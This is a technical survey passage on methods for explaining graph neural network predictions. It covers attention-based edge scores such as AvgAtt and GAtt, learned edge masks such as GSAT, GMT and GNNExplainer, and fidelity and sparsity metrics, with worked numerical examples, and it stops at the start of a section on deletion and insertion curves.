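Designers of graph networks still disagree about what this means for their models. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) review the dispute and conclude that attention needs careful treatment. Their layer combines attention weights with the fixed weights of a GCN. It uses one head and static attention because they consider a single global ranking of nodes easier to interpret.

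### Averaging over layers and heads

A network with several layers and heads has many weights for each edge, and a user usually wants a single score. The simplest approach is to average them. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) used the average over all attention layers as a baseline, and Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, call this method AvgAtt. If $\bar\alpha^{(l)}_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$ in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and $L$ is the number of layers, the score is

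$$\text{AvgAtt}_{uv} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(l)}_{uv}.$$

The order of averaging matters when layers have different numbers of heads. The original GAT for Cora has eight heads in its first layer and one in its second. Averaging within each layer and then across layers gives the second layer half of the influence on the score, whereas averaging all nine weights at once gives it one ninth.

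AvgAtt ignores where an edge lies relative to the target node, whose prediction the user wants to explain. Suppose a two-layer network classifies node 27, whose neighbour 40 has a neighbour 70. The edge from 70 to 40 can affect the prediction only in the first layer, when 40 collects information that it then passes to 27. In the second layer, the edge helps compute node 40's final vector, which the prediction for 27 does not use. AvgAtt still counts the edge's attention weights from both layers equally. It also gives the edge the same score for every target node, so Ying and colleagues' objection to attention weights applies to it too.

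### Following the weights to the target node

Attention rollout, a method for transformers (the architecture behind BERT), had already taken position into account. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the method, which treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to the next. Rollout multiplies the weights along every path from an input word to the output and adds up the products. Transformers also add each position's old vector to the result of the attention step, so rollout replaces each attention matrix $A$ with $0.5A + 0.5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

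Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each word. In a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, the correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, neither method's correlation exceeded 0.13. They caution that rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats the products as a description of how attention spreads information, not as the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors.

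Shin and colleagues developed a related method for graphs, GAtt, which scores edges instead of input words. It starts from the computation tree of the target node, which has the target at the top. Below the target are all the nodes that send it a message in the last layer, including the target itself because of the self-loop. Below each of these are the nodes that send it a message in the layer before, and so on down to the first layer. The same edge can appear in several places in the tree, and a path from one of these places up to the target is called a flow.

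GAtt computes the score of an edge as follows:

1. Find every place where the edge appears in the tree.
2. For each place, multiply the edge's weight in that layer by the weights of all later edges on the way to the target.
3. Add up the products.

The example in the paper comes from an artificial dataset called Infection, in which a network must predict how far each node is from the nearest infected one. The network has two layers with one head each, and the target is node 27. The edge from 40 to 27 appears twice in the tree. In the second layer it leads directly to the target and has a weight of 0.25. In the first layer it has a weight of 0.9, but the result must then pass through the self-loop of node 27, which has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. The score is therefore

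$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475.$$

AvgAtt would give this edge a score of $(0.25 + 0.9)/2 = 0.575$. The difference is larger for edges further away. If the edge from 70 to 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, its AvgAtt score would be 0.9, higher than the score of the edge from 40 to 27, but its GAtt score would be only $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$, because everything it carries must pass through the edge from 40 to 27.

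In general, let $t$ be the target node. If the edge from $u$ to $v$ appears in layer $m$, the rest of the flow is a path $v = w_m, w_{m+1}, \dots, w_L = t$, with one step for each remaining layer. The GAtt score is

$$\phi^{t}_{uv} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\ \sum_{\substack{w_m,\dots,w_L \\ w_m = v,\; w_L = t}} \alpha^{(m)}_{uv} \prod_{k=m+1}^{L} \alpha^{(k)}_{w_{k-1}w_k}.$$

For an occurrence in the last layer there are no later steps, and the product equals one.

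Matrices give the same result without drawing the tree. Let $A^{(l)}$ contain the weights of layer $l$, with the receiving node as the row and the sending node as the column. Multiplying these matrices sums over all the paths between two nodes, so

$$\phi^{t}_{uv} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{tv}\,\big[A^{(m)}\big]_{vu},$$

where the first factor is the identity matrix when $m = L$.

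The GAtt score of an edge is also the expected number of times a random walk crosses it. The walk starts at the target and goes backwards through the layers, choosing each step with a probability equal to the attention weight. In the example, the walk crosses from 27 to 40 in its first step with probability 0.25. It stays at 27 with probability 0.25, and then crosses in its second step with probability 0.9.

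Because the walk takes one step per layer, the scores of all edges, including self-loops, always add up to the number of layers, whether the network is certain of its prediction or almost undecided. In a two-layer network, at least half of the total goes to edges that enter the target, and an edge further out cannot score higher than the edge that connects it to the target. For example, if node 70 is infected, the edge from 70 to 40 may decide the prediction at 27, but its score cannot exceed 0.25.

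Shin and colleagues favor nearby edges deliberately, arguing that closer edges tend to matter more because they appear more often in the tree. The correlation between an edge's distance from the target and its number of appearances was −0.79 in Cora, but only −0.26 in Texas, a graph of university web pages. These correlations describe the structure of the graphs and do not establish how much a trained neural network relies on its closest edges.

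### Heads, directions and whole graphs

For networks with several heads, Shin and colleagues average the weights across heads in each layer before applying GAtt. This treats every sequence of heads as equally important, even if later layers make little use of some heads.

An undirected edge has a separate score for each direction. In the example, the edge from 40 to 27 scores 0.475, while the opposite direction can score at most 0.25 because its information must return to 27 through node 40. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish between ranking the two directions separately and adding their scores to rank the edge as a whole. The choice affects which edges a user sees first, and ranking the directions separately doubles the length of the list.

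When the network classifies a whole graph, such as a molecule, there is no single target node. If the readout adds up the vectors of all nodes, Shin and colleagues compute each edge's GAtt score with every node in turn as the target, then add up the scores.

### The cost of computing GAtt

GAtt requires no training, has no settings to tune and always gives the same scores for the same weights. The matrix products can be reused across targets, which avoids much of the repeated work of building a full tree for each one. Once these products are computed, scoring an edge takes about one multiplication per layer. Storing them is more demanding, because they can have an entry for every pair of nodes up to $L-1$ links apart.

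Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on a two-layer GAT for the citation network ogbn-arxiv, where it scored the edges for 10,000 target nodes in 924 seconds. A simple gradient method took 232 seconds, GNNExplainer took more than eight hours, and PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to produce the scores, took almost 15 hours. A version of GAtt that computes all the scores for a target at once reduced the time for 400 nodes on a small artificial graph from 23.8 seconds to 0.48 seconds, but it ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv.

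### What GAtt does not correct

In a single-layer network, each edge into the target appears once in the tree, with no later edges to multiply by, so its GAtt score is its attention weight. In the running example, GAtt gives 0.676 for a, 0.249 for b and 0.075 for c. It still ranks a above b, although b contributes eleven times as much to the target logit.

With more layers, GAtt multiplies by more attention weights, but it never uses the messages. Its scores are positive even for edges that lower the target logit, and they are the same for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes the same limitation of attention rollout, which scores the parts of an image regardless of which class has the highest logit.

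Gradients are one way to include the messages. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes a method that assigns a number to each edge and calculates how quickly the output changes with that number. In the running example, if each number multiplies its edge's message and starts at 1, the gradients of the target logit are 0.068 for a, 0.746 for b and −0.075 for c. These equal the contributions, so their order and signs are correct. The method can also identify important paths when applied to the computation graph, where an edge has a separate copy in each layer. In deeper networks, however, a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the edge.

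## Edge masks learned separately from the attention weights

Attention weights are learned to help a network make predictions, and their use as explanations is secondary. An edge mask, by contrast, is learned specifically to separate the edges a prediction needs from the rest. It assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the edge's message passes, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Self-explaining networks learn the mask together with the classifier, while post-hoc methods fit it after the classifier is trained.

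### How GSAT trains a mask with the model

Graph stochastic attention (GSAT) is a self-explaining network for classifying whole graphs, which Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. If the graph is a molecule, one training pass works as follows:

1. A graph neural network such as GIN computes a vector for every atom.
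2. For each bond, a small neural network takes the vectors of the two atoms and outputs a number. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns this number into a keep-probability $p_{uv}$ between 0 and 1.
3. GSAT draws a random mask value $m_{uv}$ for each bond, which is 1 with probability $p_{uv}$ and 0 otherwise. Each draw is independent of the others.
4. The same graph neural network processes the molecule again, now with each message multiplied by its mask value, and a final layer predicts the label.

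Step 3 causes a difficulty for training, which relies on gradients. A tiny change in $p_{uv}$ almost never turns a 0 into a 1, so the gradient through the draw is zero. GSAT therefore uses a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax trick. For a choice between two outcomes, the substitute is

$$m_{uv} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{p_{uv}}{1-p_{uv}} + \log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right]\right),$$

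where $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a small positive number called the temperature. With $p_{uv} = 0.7$ and $\tau = 0.1$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.9998, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 gives 0.005. The value is above one half whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.3, which happens 70% of the time. The results are close to real draws, but they change smoothly with $p_{uv}$.

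The loss has two parts. One is the usual classification loss, and the other is a penalty on every edge whose keep-probability differs from a base rate $r$:

$$\text{penalty}(p) = p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

A factor $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. Miao and colleagues use $r = 0.7$ by default, which gives these values:

| Keep-probability | Penalty | Effect on the edge |
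|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.204 | always removed |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | removed half of the time |
| 0.7 | 0 | removed 30% of the time |
| 0.9 | 0.116 | removed 10% of the time |
| 1 | 0.357 | always kept |

If an edge has no bearing on the label, dropping it at random does no harm, and the penalty pulls its keep-probability to 0.7. If the label depends on the edge, the classifier makes mistakes when the edge is missing, so the classification loss pushes the probability towards 1, provided this reduces the loss by more than the penalty of $0.357\beta$. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest probabilities. A cutoff at 0.5 would not work, because even an irrelevant edge has a keep-probability of about 0.7.

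GSAT thus limits how much reliable information passes through the mask, but not how many edges it keeps. Miao and colleagues chose this approach because the relevant parts of a graph vary widely in size. For example, a group that makes a molecule insoluble in water can be a single chlorine atom or ten carbon atoms with their hydrogens, and one molecule may contain several such groups far apart. GSAT is based on the information bottleneck, the principle of finding the subgraph that contains as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the input.

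Miao and colleagues proved that the ideal version of this objective selects exactly the subgraph that determines the label. The proof assumes that the subgraph and the label determine each other, apart from independent noise. This is a strong assumption. In the mutagenicity data, both nitro and amino groups count as correct explanations, so the label "mutagenic" does not determine which of them a molecule contains. The theorem covers only the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

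Miao and colleagues found that both the random draws and the penalty improved GSAT's explanations on Spurious-Motif, an artificial dataset in which the label depends only on which of three motifs a graph contains. Each motif is attached to a base, which is a tree, a ladder or a wheel, and in the training graphs it usually comes with the same base. A network can therefore do well in training by recognising the base, but this fails in the test graphs, where the pairing is random. They measured the explanations by AUC, the probability that an edge in the motif gets a higher score than an edge outside it, where 50% is chance. With the usual pairing in 70% of the training graphs, GSAT's AUC was 74.1%. It fell to 65.9% without the penalty and to 55.8% when the network multiplied messages by the keep-probabilities themselves instead of random draws.

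On most datasets, the mask did not lower GSAT's accuracy. On the same version of Spurious-Motif, GSAT classified 49.1% of the test graphs correctly, and a plain GIN classified 39.0% correctly. The two networks performed about equally well on a benchmark of molecules tested against HIV.

### Independent gates compared with a softmax

In GSAT, one edge's keep-probability can change without affecting the others, whereas the attention weights at a node have a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others. The table shows the difference by applying a softmax and a sigmoid to the running example's scores of 2, 1 and −0.2, and then again with the score of a raised to 4.

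| Neighbour | Softmax, original scores | Softmax, a raised to 4 | Sigmoid, original scores | Sigmoid, a raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.676 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| b | 0.249 | 0.047 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| c | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The softmax reduces b's weight by four fifths although nothing about b has changed, while the sigmoid leaves the values of b and c the same. Unlike attention weights, gates can also all be low. If every score were −5, for example, each gate would be 0.007.

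This removes two obstacles to interpreting attention weights. Gates at different nodes are on the same scale, so an edge does not get a low value just because its node has hundreds of neighbours. GSAT also has one gate per edge for the whole network, so gates do not need to be averaged over layers and heads. But like an attention weight, a gate has no sign and does not belong to a particular class. A value near 1 means the classifier needs the edge to tell the classes apart, but the edge may well count against the class the network predicts.

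### Averaged edges and averaged predictions

After training, a network with random gates needs to make deterministic predictions. *i-WiViG* (2025), which presents an interpretable graph network for images, describes GSAT as using each edge's keep-probability as its weight. The classifier therefore receives one "soft" graph in which every edge is partly present.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, object that this differs from what the probabilities mean. The keep-probabilities describe a collection of possible subgraphs, some more likely than others. The prediction that corresponds to them is the average of the classifier's outputs over all these subgraphs:

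$$F(p) = \sum_{S} f(S)\prod_{e\in S}p_e\prod_{e\notin S}(1-p_e),$$

where $f(S)$ is the classifier's output for subgraph $S$. Using the soft graph means averaging the edges first and classifying once. The two results agree if the output is a weighted sum of the mask values, but neural networks are rarely that simple.

Suppose a classifier detects a pattern that needs two edges, with the output

$$f = \max(0,\; m_1 + m_2 - 1).$$

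The output is 1 if both edges are present and 0 otherwise. If each edge is kept with probability 0.5, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. Only one combination contains both edges, so the average output is 0.25, but the soft graph with $m_1 = m_2 = 0.5$ gives an output of 0.

The error also affects training. When both keep-probabilities are 0.4, the average output is 0.16, and raising either probability would increase it. But the output is 0 for the soft graph and for every soft graph close to it, so the gradient is zero. Training on soft graphs therefore provides no signal to raise the two probabilities, even if this pattern is the correct evidence for the label.

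Even without a function such as the maximum, the two kinds of average differ once the network has two layers. Information can pass along an edge in the first layer and come back along it in the second. If both directions share a gate with a keep-probability of 0.5, the soft graph multiplies this information by $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. In the random subgraphs, the edge is present for both steps or for neither, so the average factor is 0.5. Chen and colleagues proved that no linear graph network with more than one layer of masked messages can reproduce the average over subgraphs from a single soft graph.

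GSAT draws random values during training, unlike the fully soft version that Chen and colleagues analyse. These Gumbel-softmax values still lie between 0 and 1, and how closely they approximate real subgraphs depends on the temperature.

To test whether the problem matters in practice, Chen and colleagues replaced a trained network's mask with random masks whose underlying scores had the same mean and spread, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. They call this measure counterfactual fidelity, and it should be high if the classifier depends on which edges the mask highlights. On BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset with planted motifs, and on Mutag, GSAT's counterfactual fidelity was only a third to a half that of networks averaging their predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs.

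### GMT and other self-explaining networks

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose the graph multilinear network (GMT), which has two versions. GMT-lin applies the mask in only one layer and uses the ordinary graph in the others, so no mask value is multiplied by another. GMT-sam draws several complete subgraphs, classifies each one and averages the predictions. In the example with two edges, the average of 100 draws would typically be within about 0.04 of the correct 0.25. After this training, GMT-sam freezes the part that produces the mask and trains a new classifier on its output, so it can classify a new graph without repeated sampling.

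Chen and colleagues compared both versions with GSAT, using GIN as the underlying network. The table gives the AUC for finding the correct edges. Each Spurious-Motif percentage is the share of training graphs in which the motif comes with its usual base.

| Method | Mutag | Spurious-Motif, 50% | Spurious-Motif, 70% | Spurious-Motif, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 99.4 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
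| GMT-lin | 99.9 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| GMT-sam | 99.9 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 73.5 |

Scores on Mutag are already close to the maximum. GMT-sam did best on two versions of Spurious-Motif, and the much simpler GMT-lin did best on the version with the most misleading training graphs.

Accuracy also rose, but mainly because of the new classifier. In the 50% version of Spurious-Motif, GMT-sam classified 46.9% of the test graphs correctly with its original classifier, about the same as GSAT's 47.5%. Training a new classifier on the frozen mask raised this to 60.1%, while the same procedure did not help GSAT, which scored 46.5%. GMT-sam's mask therefore seems to block the misleading base better than GSAT's, and GMT-sam's original classifier had not made full use of it.

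Comparisons often include two other self-explaining networks, DIR and SMGNN. DIR repeatedly splits training graphs into parts and recombines them to find subgraphs whose relation to the label does not depend on their surroundings. SMGNN has one part that scores the input graph and another that predicts from the scored graph.

All these networks can give inconsistent explanations when retrained with a different random seed. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report this problem in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. They attribute it to redundancy, meaning that a weak preference for concise explanations lets unnecessary edges into the subgraph. Since these edges make little difference to the prediction, different training runs can include different ones. Tai and colleagues found redundancy difficult to eliminate and suggest combining the explanations of several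 models. GSAT is a clear example of a weak preference, since its default penalty is larger for removing an edge than for keeping it.

### GNNExplainer: a mask for one prediction

A post-hoc method such as GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for each prediction of a network that is already trained. This lets a bank or laboratory explain a network it already uses. If it trained a new network with a built-in mask instead, the explanation would describe the new network.

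Ying and colleagues start from the idea that a good subgraph should tell us as much as possible about the network's prediction. Since the network is fixed, this amounts to finding a small subgraph from which it predicts with as little uncertainty as possible. Trying every subgraph is out of the question: a region with only 30 edges has more than a billion of them. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge an adjustable number $M_e$, turns it into a mask value with the sigmoid, and improves all the values together by gradient descent. In the version for explaining a predicted class $y$, the quantity to minimise is

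$$-\log P\big(y \mid A\odot\sigma(M),\, X\big) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_e \sigma(M_e) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_e H\big(\sigma(M_e)\big).$$

Here $A\odot\sigma(M)$ is the graph with every edge multiplied by its mask value, and $X$ contains the node features, for which GNNExplainer can learn a similar mask. The first term is small when the network gives class $y$ a high probability. The second increases with every edge that remains. The third uses the entropy $H$, which is 0.693 for a mask value of 0.5 and 0.199 for 0.95, so minimizing it pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. After learning the mask, GNNExplainer discards the edges with low values.

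In the running example, suppose that the mask multiplies the messages and leaves the attention weights alone, and that the aim is simply to raise the target logit. The masked output is

$$0.068\,m_a + 0.746\,m_b - 0.075\,m_c.$$

Without a size penalty, the best mask keeps a and b and removes c, which raises the output from 0.739 to 0.814. With a penalty of 0.1 per edge, it keeps only b, the edge that matters most, although a has the largest attention weight. Both masks drop c, even though c influenced the original output, because the objective rewards a high probability for the predicted class rather than a faithful reproduction of the network's computation. Identifying evidence against the prediction would require a different objective.

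The objection that Chen and colleagues raise against soft graphs also applies to GNNExplainer. Ying and colleagues begin with an average over random subgraphs and replace it with a single prediction from the average graph. This step would be justified if the objective were convex, but they acknowledge that it isn't for neural networks. They report that the method still often finds good explanations. Because the search can end in different local minima, repeated runs on the same prediction may give different masks.

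The method also leaves open how many edges to show. In experiments on artificial graphs, Ying and colleagues set the size limit to the size of the planted motif, which a user with real data would not know. For real datasets, they set it to 10.

### PGExplainer and GraphMask: one explainer for many predictions

GNNExplainer searches for each prediction's mask from scratch. PGExplainer instead trains one small neural network, on many predictions at once, to predict the mask value of any edge from the vectors of the nodes at its ends. The trained network can then score the edges of a new graph without another search. However, it must give two edges the same value if their end nodes have the same vectors, even if a separate search would have given them different values.

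GraphMask also trains a shared predictor, but gives each edge a separate gate in every layer. In the earlier example with target node 27, the edge from 70 to 40 could affect the prediction only in the first layer. GraphMask can keep that edge's message in the first layer and drop it in the second, whereas a method with one value per edge has to use the same value in both. GraphMask replaces each dropped message with a learned vector instead of zero. It is trained to drop as many messages as possible while keeping the prediction nearly the same.

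PGExplainer and GraphMask use random gates during training, as GSAT does. Miao and colleagues point out that the randomness in these two methods only makes it possible to search for a small subgraph with gradients. In GSAT, it also hides information from the classifier.

Miao and colleagues compared how well the methods found the known correct edges. The figures are AUCs averaged over ten runs, with GIN as the underlying network. The Spurious-Motif figures are for the version in which 70% of the training graphs have the usual pairing.

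| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | Spurious-Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 | 60.9 | 72.3 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 | 62.2 | 73.1 |
| GSAT | 98.7 | 99.6 | 74.1 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the post-hoc methods to their fixed classifier. The classifier learned from complete graphs, so its output for a small subgraph may not accurately reflect the information that subgraph contains about the label. The results also depended heavily on which trained network the methods explained. The original PGExplainer paper, which used a selected network, had reported an AUC of 87.3 on Mutag.

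On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask produced good explanations in the first five to ten passes through the data, while their loss was still high. As training continued, the loss fell and the explanations got worse. Real data usually has no known correct explanation to compare with, so a user would not know when to stop training.

But the comparison measures plausibility. The plain GIN classified only 39.0% of the Spurious-Motif test graphs correctly, where guessing among the three classes would give 33%, so it had evidently not learned to rely on the motif. A faithful explanation of its predictions should therefore highlight something else, and would get a low AUC. GSAT's higher AUC may show that it trains a better network, not that it explains a given network better. Training the mask and the classifier together can also produce a mask that hides what the classifier uses.

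### Why a mask inside the attention score gets a weak signal

When the network to be explained is a graph attention network, the mask can multiply the message after the softmax, as in the example for GNNExplainer, or change the attention score before the softmax. It changes the score when software passes the mask to the layer as an edge feature, which the layer uses to compute its scores.

Gradient descent can adjust a mask value only if changing it affects the output. Consider one attention layer with weights $\alpha_i$, message values $x_i$ and output $y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. Raising the score $s_i$ of one neighbour slightly has two effects. Its own weight grows at the rate $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$, and the weight of every other neighbour $j$ shrinks at the rate $\alpha_i\alpha_j$, because the total must remain one. Together they give

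$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,\big(x_i - \bar x_{-i}\big),$$

where $\bar x_{-i}$ is the weighted average of the other neighbours' message values. The running example gives the following values:

| Neighbour | $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | Message value minus average of the others | Gradient for the score | Gradient for a mask on the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.219 | −1.97 | −0.432 | 0.068 |
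| b | 0.187 | 3.01 | 0.563 | 0.746 |
| c | 0.069 | −1.88 | −0.130 | −0.075 |

The results at the two places can even have opposite signs. Edge a contributes positively to the output, but lowering its score would shift weight to b and raise the output, so the gradient with respect to a's score is negative.

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is at most 0.25, and it is close to zero when a node has many neighbours with similar weights or when one edge has almost all the weight. For example, it is 0.0099 for each of 100 equal weights of 0.01, and also for a single weight of 0.99. If a node has only one incoming edge, that edge's weight is always 1 and the gradient is exactly zero, because changing the score cannot change the weight.

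The gradient shrinks further before it reaches $P_i$, the learned parameter behind the mask. If the layer computes the score as $s_i + w\,\sigma(P_i)$, where $w$ is a fixed coefficient, the gradient is also multiplied by $w$ and by the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most 0.25. With 100 equal weights and $w = 1$, at most 0.0025 of the difference between the message and the others remains.

Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, derived the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for this kind of mask to explain why CF-GNNExplainer struggles with attention networks. CF-GNNExplainer learns a mask to find the fewest edges whose deletion would change a prediction. The *ATEX-CF* derivation includes a score's effect on its own weight but not on the other weights. The complete formula has the same factor, but the sign may differ, as edge a shows.

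At nodes with many neighbours, which Zhang and colleagues mostly blame for the weak signal, a mask on the message does almost as badly as a mask in the score. The gradient for a mask on the message is $\alpha_i x_i$, so with 100 equal weights it keeps 0.01 of the message value, compared with 0.0099 for a mask in the score. A GCN also gives each message less weight at such a node, but the weight falls more slowly. For a neighbour with three edges of its own, the fixed weight at a node with 100 neighbours is about 0.05. The two placements differ mainly at dominant edges. With a weight of 0.99, a mask on the message keeps 0.99 of the signal, a hundred times as much as a mask in the score. The edges an attention layer relies on most are therefore among the hardest to learn about with a mask in the score.

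A mask applied to the score may also fail to remove an edge. Suppose $w = 1$ and the score of b is 1 when its mask value is 1. Lowering the mask value to 0 reduces the score to 0, but the weight of b only falls from 0.249 to 0.109. The edge keeps nearly half of its weight, even though a mask value of 0 is supposed to delete it. Removing the edge completely would require a score of minus infinity.

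The experiments in *ATEX-CF* only partly fit the derivation. They used Loan-Decision, an artificial social network of 1,000 people, and a graph neural network that predicts whether each person gets a loan. Each method could change at most five edges, and the table gives the share of people whose prediction it changed. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer do not search for edge changes that alter the prediction, so Zhang and colleagues deleted the edges that these methods ranked highest.

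| Method | GCN | GAT | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 45% | no result given | no result given |
| GNNExplainer | 16% | 1% | 30% |
| PGExplainer | 10% | 8% | 39% |
| ATEX-CF | 68% | 47% | 44% |

Zhang and colleagues describe CF-GNNExplainer's optimisation as often unstable on both attention networks. GNNExplainer's drop from 16% to 1% on GAT would also be expected if the mask received almost no signal. But the graph transformer also computes its weights with a softmax, and GNNExplainer did almost twice as well on it as on the GCN. So a weak gradient can be only part of the explanation, and the three networks may also differ in how easily their predictions change.

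ATEX-CF, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses a mask in which −1 deletes an edge, 0 changes nothing and 1 adds an edge. The network always makes its prediction from a graph whose edges are either fully present or absent, and the method ignores the rounding to these three values when it computes the gradient. This avoids half-present edges and the flat parts of the sigmoid, but the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ remains for existing edges wherever the gradient still passes through a softmax. ATEX-CF may also do better on GAT because it can add edges, while the two older explainers can only delete them. Its successful changes on GAT added 0.67 edges and deleted 0.91 on average.

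## Deletion tests, insertion tests and fidelity scores

Attention weights, GAtt scores and learned masks all rank edges, so the same tests apply to all three. A tester can remove the highest-ranked edges and measure how far the network's output falls, or keep only those edges and measure how much of the output remains. Both tests need only the trained network and the ranking, not a known correct explanation, which most real datasets lack.

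### Fid+ and Fid−

Let $S_i$ be the explanation subgraph for graph $G_i$, let $G_i \setminus S_i$ be the graph without it, and let $p_{y}(G)$ be the probability the network gives to class $y$. Fid+ is the average drop in probability when the tester removes the explanation, and Fid− is the average drop when the tester keeps nothing else:

$$\text{Fid+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_{y_i}(G_i) - p_{y_i}(G_i\setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \text{Fid−} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_{y_i}(G_i) - p_{y_i}(S_i)\big].$$

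A good explanation has a high Fid+, meaning the prediction needed the highlighted edges, and a low Fid−, meaning those edges were enough on their own.

These definitions follow the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which also gives an accuracy version of each score. The accuracy version replaces the probability with 1 if the network predicts class $y_i$ and 0 if it does not. With two classes, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.55 adds 0.44 to the sum in the probability version but nothing in the accuracy version. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 adds 0.02 in the probability version and 1 in the accuracy version.

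Fidelity scores also depend on whether $y_i$ is the true label or the label the network predicted. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing explanation methods, uses the true label when the aim is to explain the phenomenon and the predicted label when the aim is to explain the model. The two labels differ when the network is wrong. Suppose it labels a mutagenic molecule harmless, but labels it mutagenic once the explanation is removed. The molecule adds 1 to the accuracy version of Fid+ if $y_i$ is the predicted label, but −1 if it is the true label, even though the explanation contains the edges that caused the mistake. Tests of faithfulness should therefore use the predicted label.

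The running example can use the target logit instead of the probability. The tester removes an edge by message suppression, which sets its message to zero and leaves all attention weights unchanged. Deleting the edge from the graph would also change the other weights and give different numbers. If the explanation is edge a, which has the largest attention weight, Fid+ is 0.068 and Fid− is 0.671. If it is edge b, Fid+ is 0.746 and Fid− is −0.007. This last value is negative because the target logit is slightly higher with b alone than with all three edges.

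Such numbers mean little without a control. The 2020 survey compared several methods with a random selection, each highlighting 30% of the graph. The table shows results for three of these methods on Graph-SST2, where each graph is a sentence with words as nodes, and on the artificial dataset BA-2Motifs. SubgraphX searches directly for the most important subgraph instead of scoring edges one by one.

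| Method | Graph-SST2, Fid+ | Graph-SST2, Fid− | BA-2Motifs, Fid+ | BA-2Motifs, Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.092 | 0.275 | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.095 | 0.199 | 0.497 | 0.534 |
| PGExplainer | 0.189 | 0.085 | 0.113 | 0.023 |
| SubgraphX | 0.315 | −0.029 | 0.864 | 0.069 |

GNNExplainer's Fid+ of 0.497 on BA-2Motifs is barely higher than the 0.490 of a random selection, which readers couldn't tell from the score alone. PGExplainer has the best Fid− on that dataset but a Fid+ far below random, so a paper that reported only one of the two scores could present it as either the best method in the table or the worst.

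### Why size matters

Sparsity is the share of the graph that an explanation leaves out:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right),$$

where $|S_i|$ and $|G_i|$ count edges, or nodes if the explanation consists of nodes. High sparsity makes an explanation easier to read, but an empty explanation has a sparsity of 1, so the score is useful only alongside the others.

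Larger explanations tend to have a higher Fid+ and a lower Fid− because they contain more of the graph. In the running example, a method that highlights only edge b has a Fid+ of 0.746 and a Fid− of −0.007. A method that follows the attention weights and highlights both a and b has a Fid+ of 0.814 and a Fid− of −0.075. The second method has better scores even though it ranks the edges worse. When each method highlights only one edge, the second has a Fid+ of 0.068, compared with 0.746 for the first. *FlowX* (2022), which scores the paths that messages take through a network, therefore compares methods only at similar levels of sparsity, as the 2020 survey had recommended.

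Equal sparsity makes methods comparable on the same graphs, but not results across different graphs. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) points out that the same sparsity can affect different inputs differently. In a molecule with 20 bonds, for example, an explanation with a sparsity of 0.7 keeps six bonds. That is more than enough for the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group, but two fused rings of six carbon atoms each have 11 bonds, so even a perfect ranking would give an incomplete explanation.

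Methods that give each edge a number between 0 and 1 need a rule for turning those numbers into a subgraph. GraphFramEx keeps the ten highest-scoring edges, while other evaluations keep every edge above a threshold. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) scored masks before and after thresholding and found that thresholding could make Fid+ extremely low. A mask that ranks edges well may therefore score poorly because of the cutoff.

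### Deletion and insertion curves

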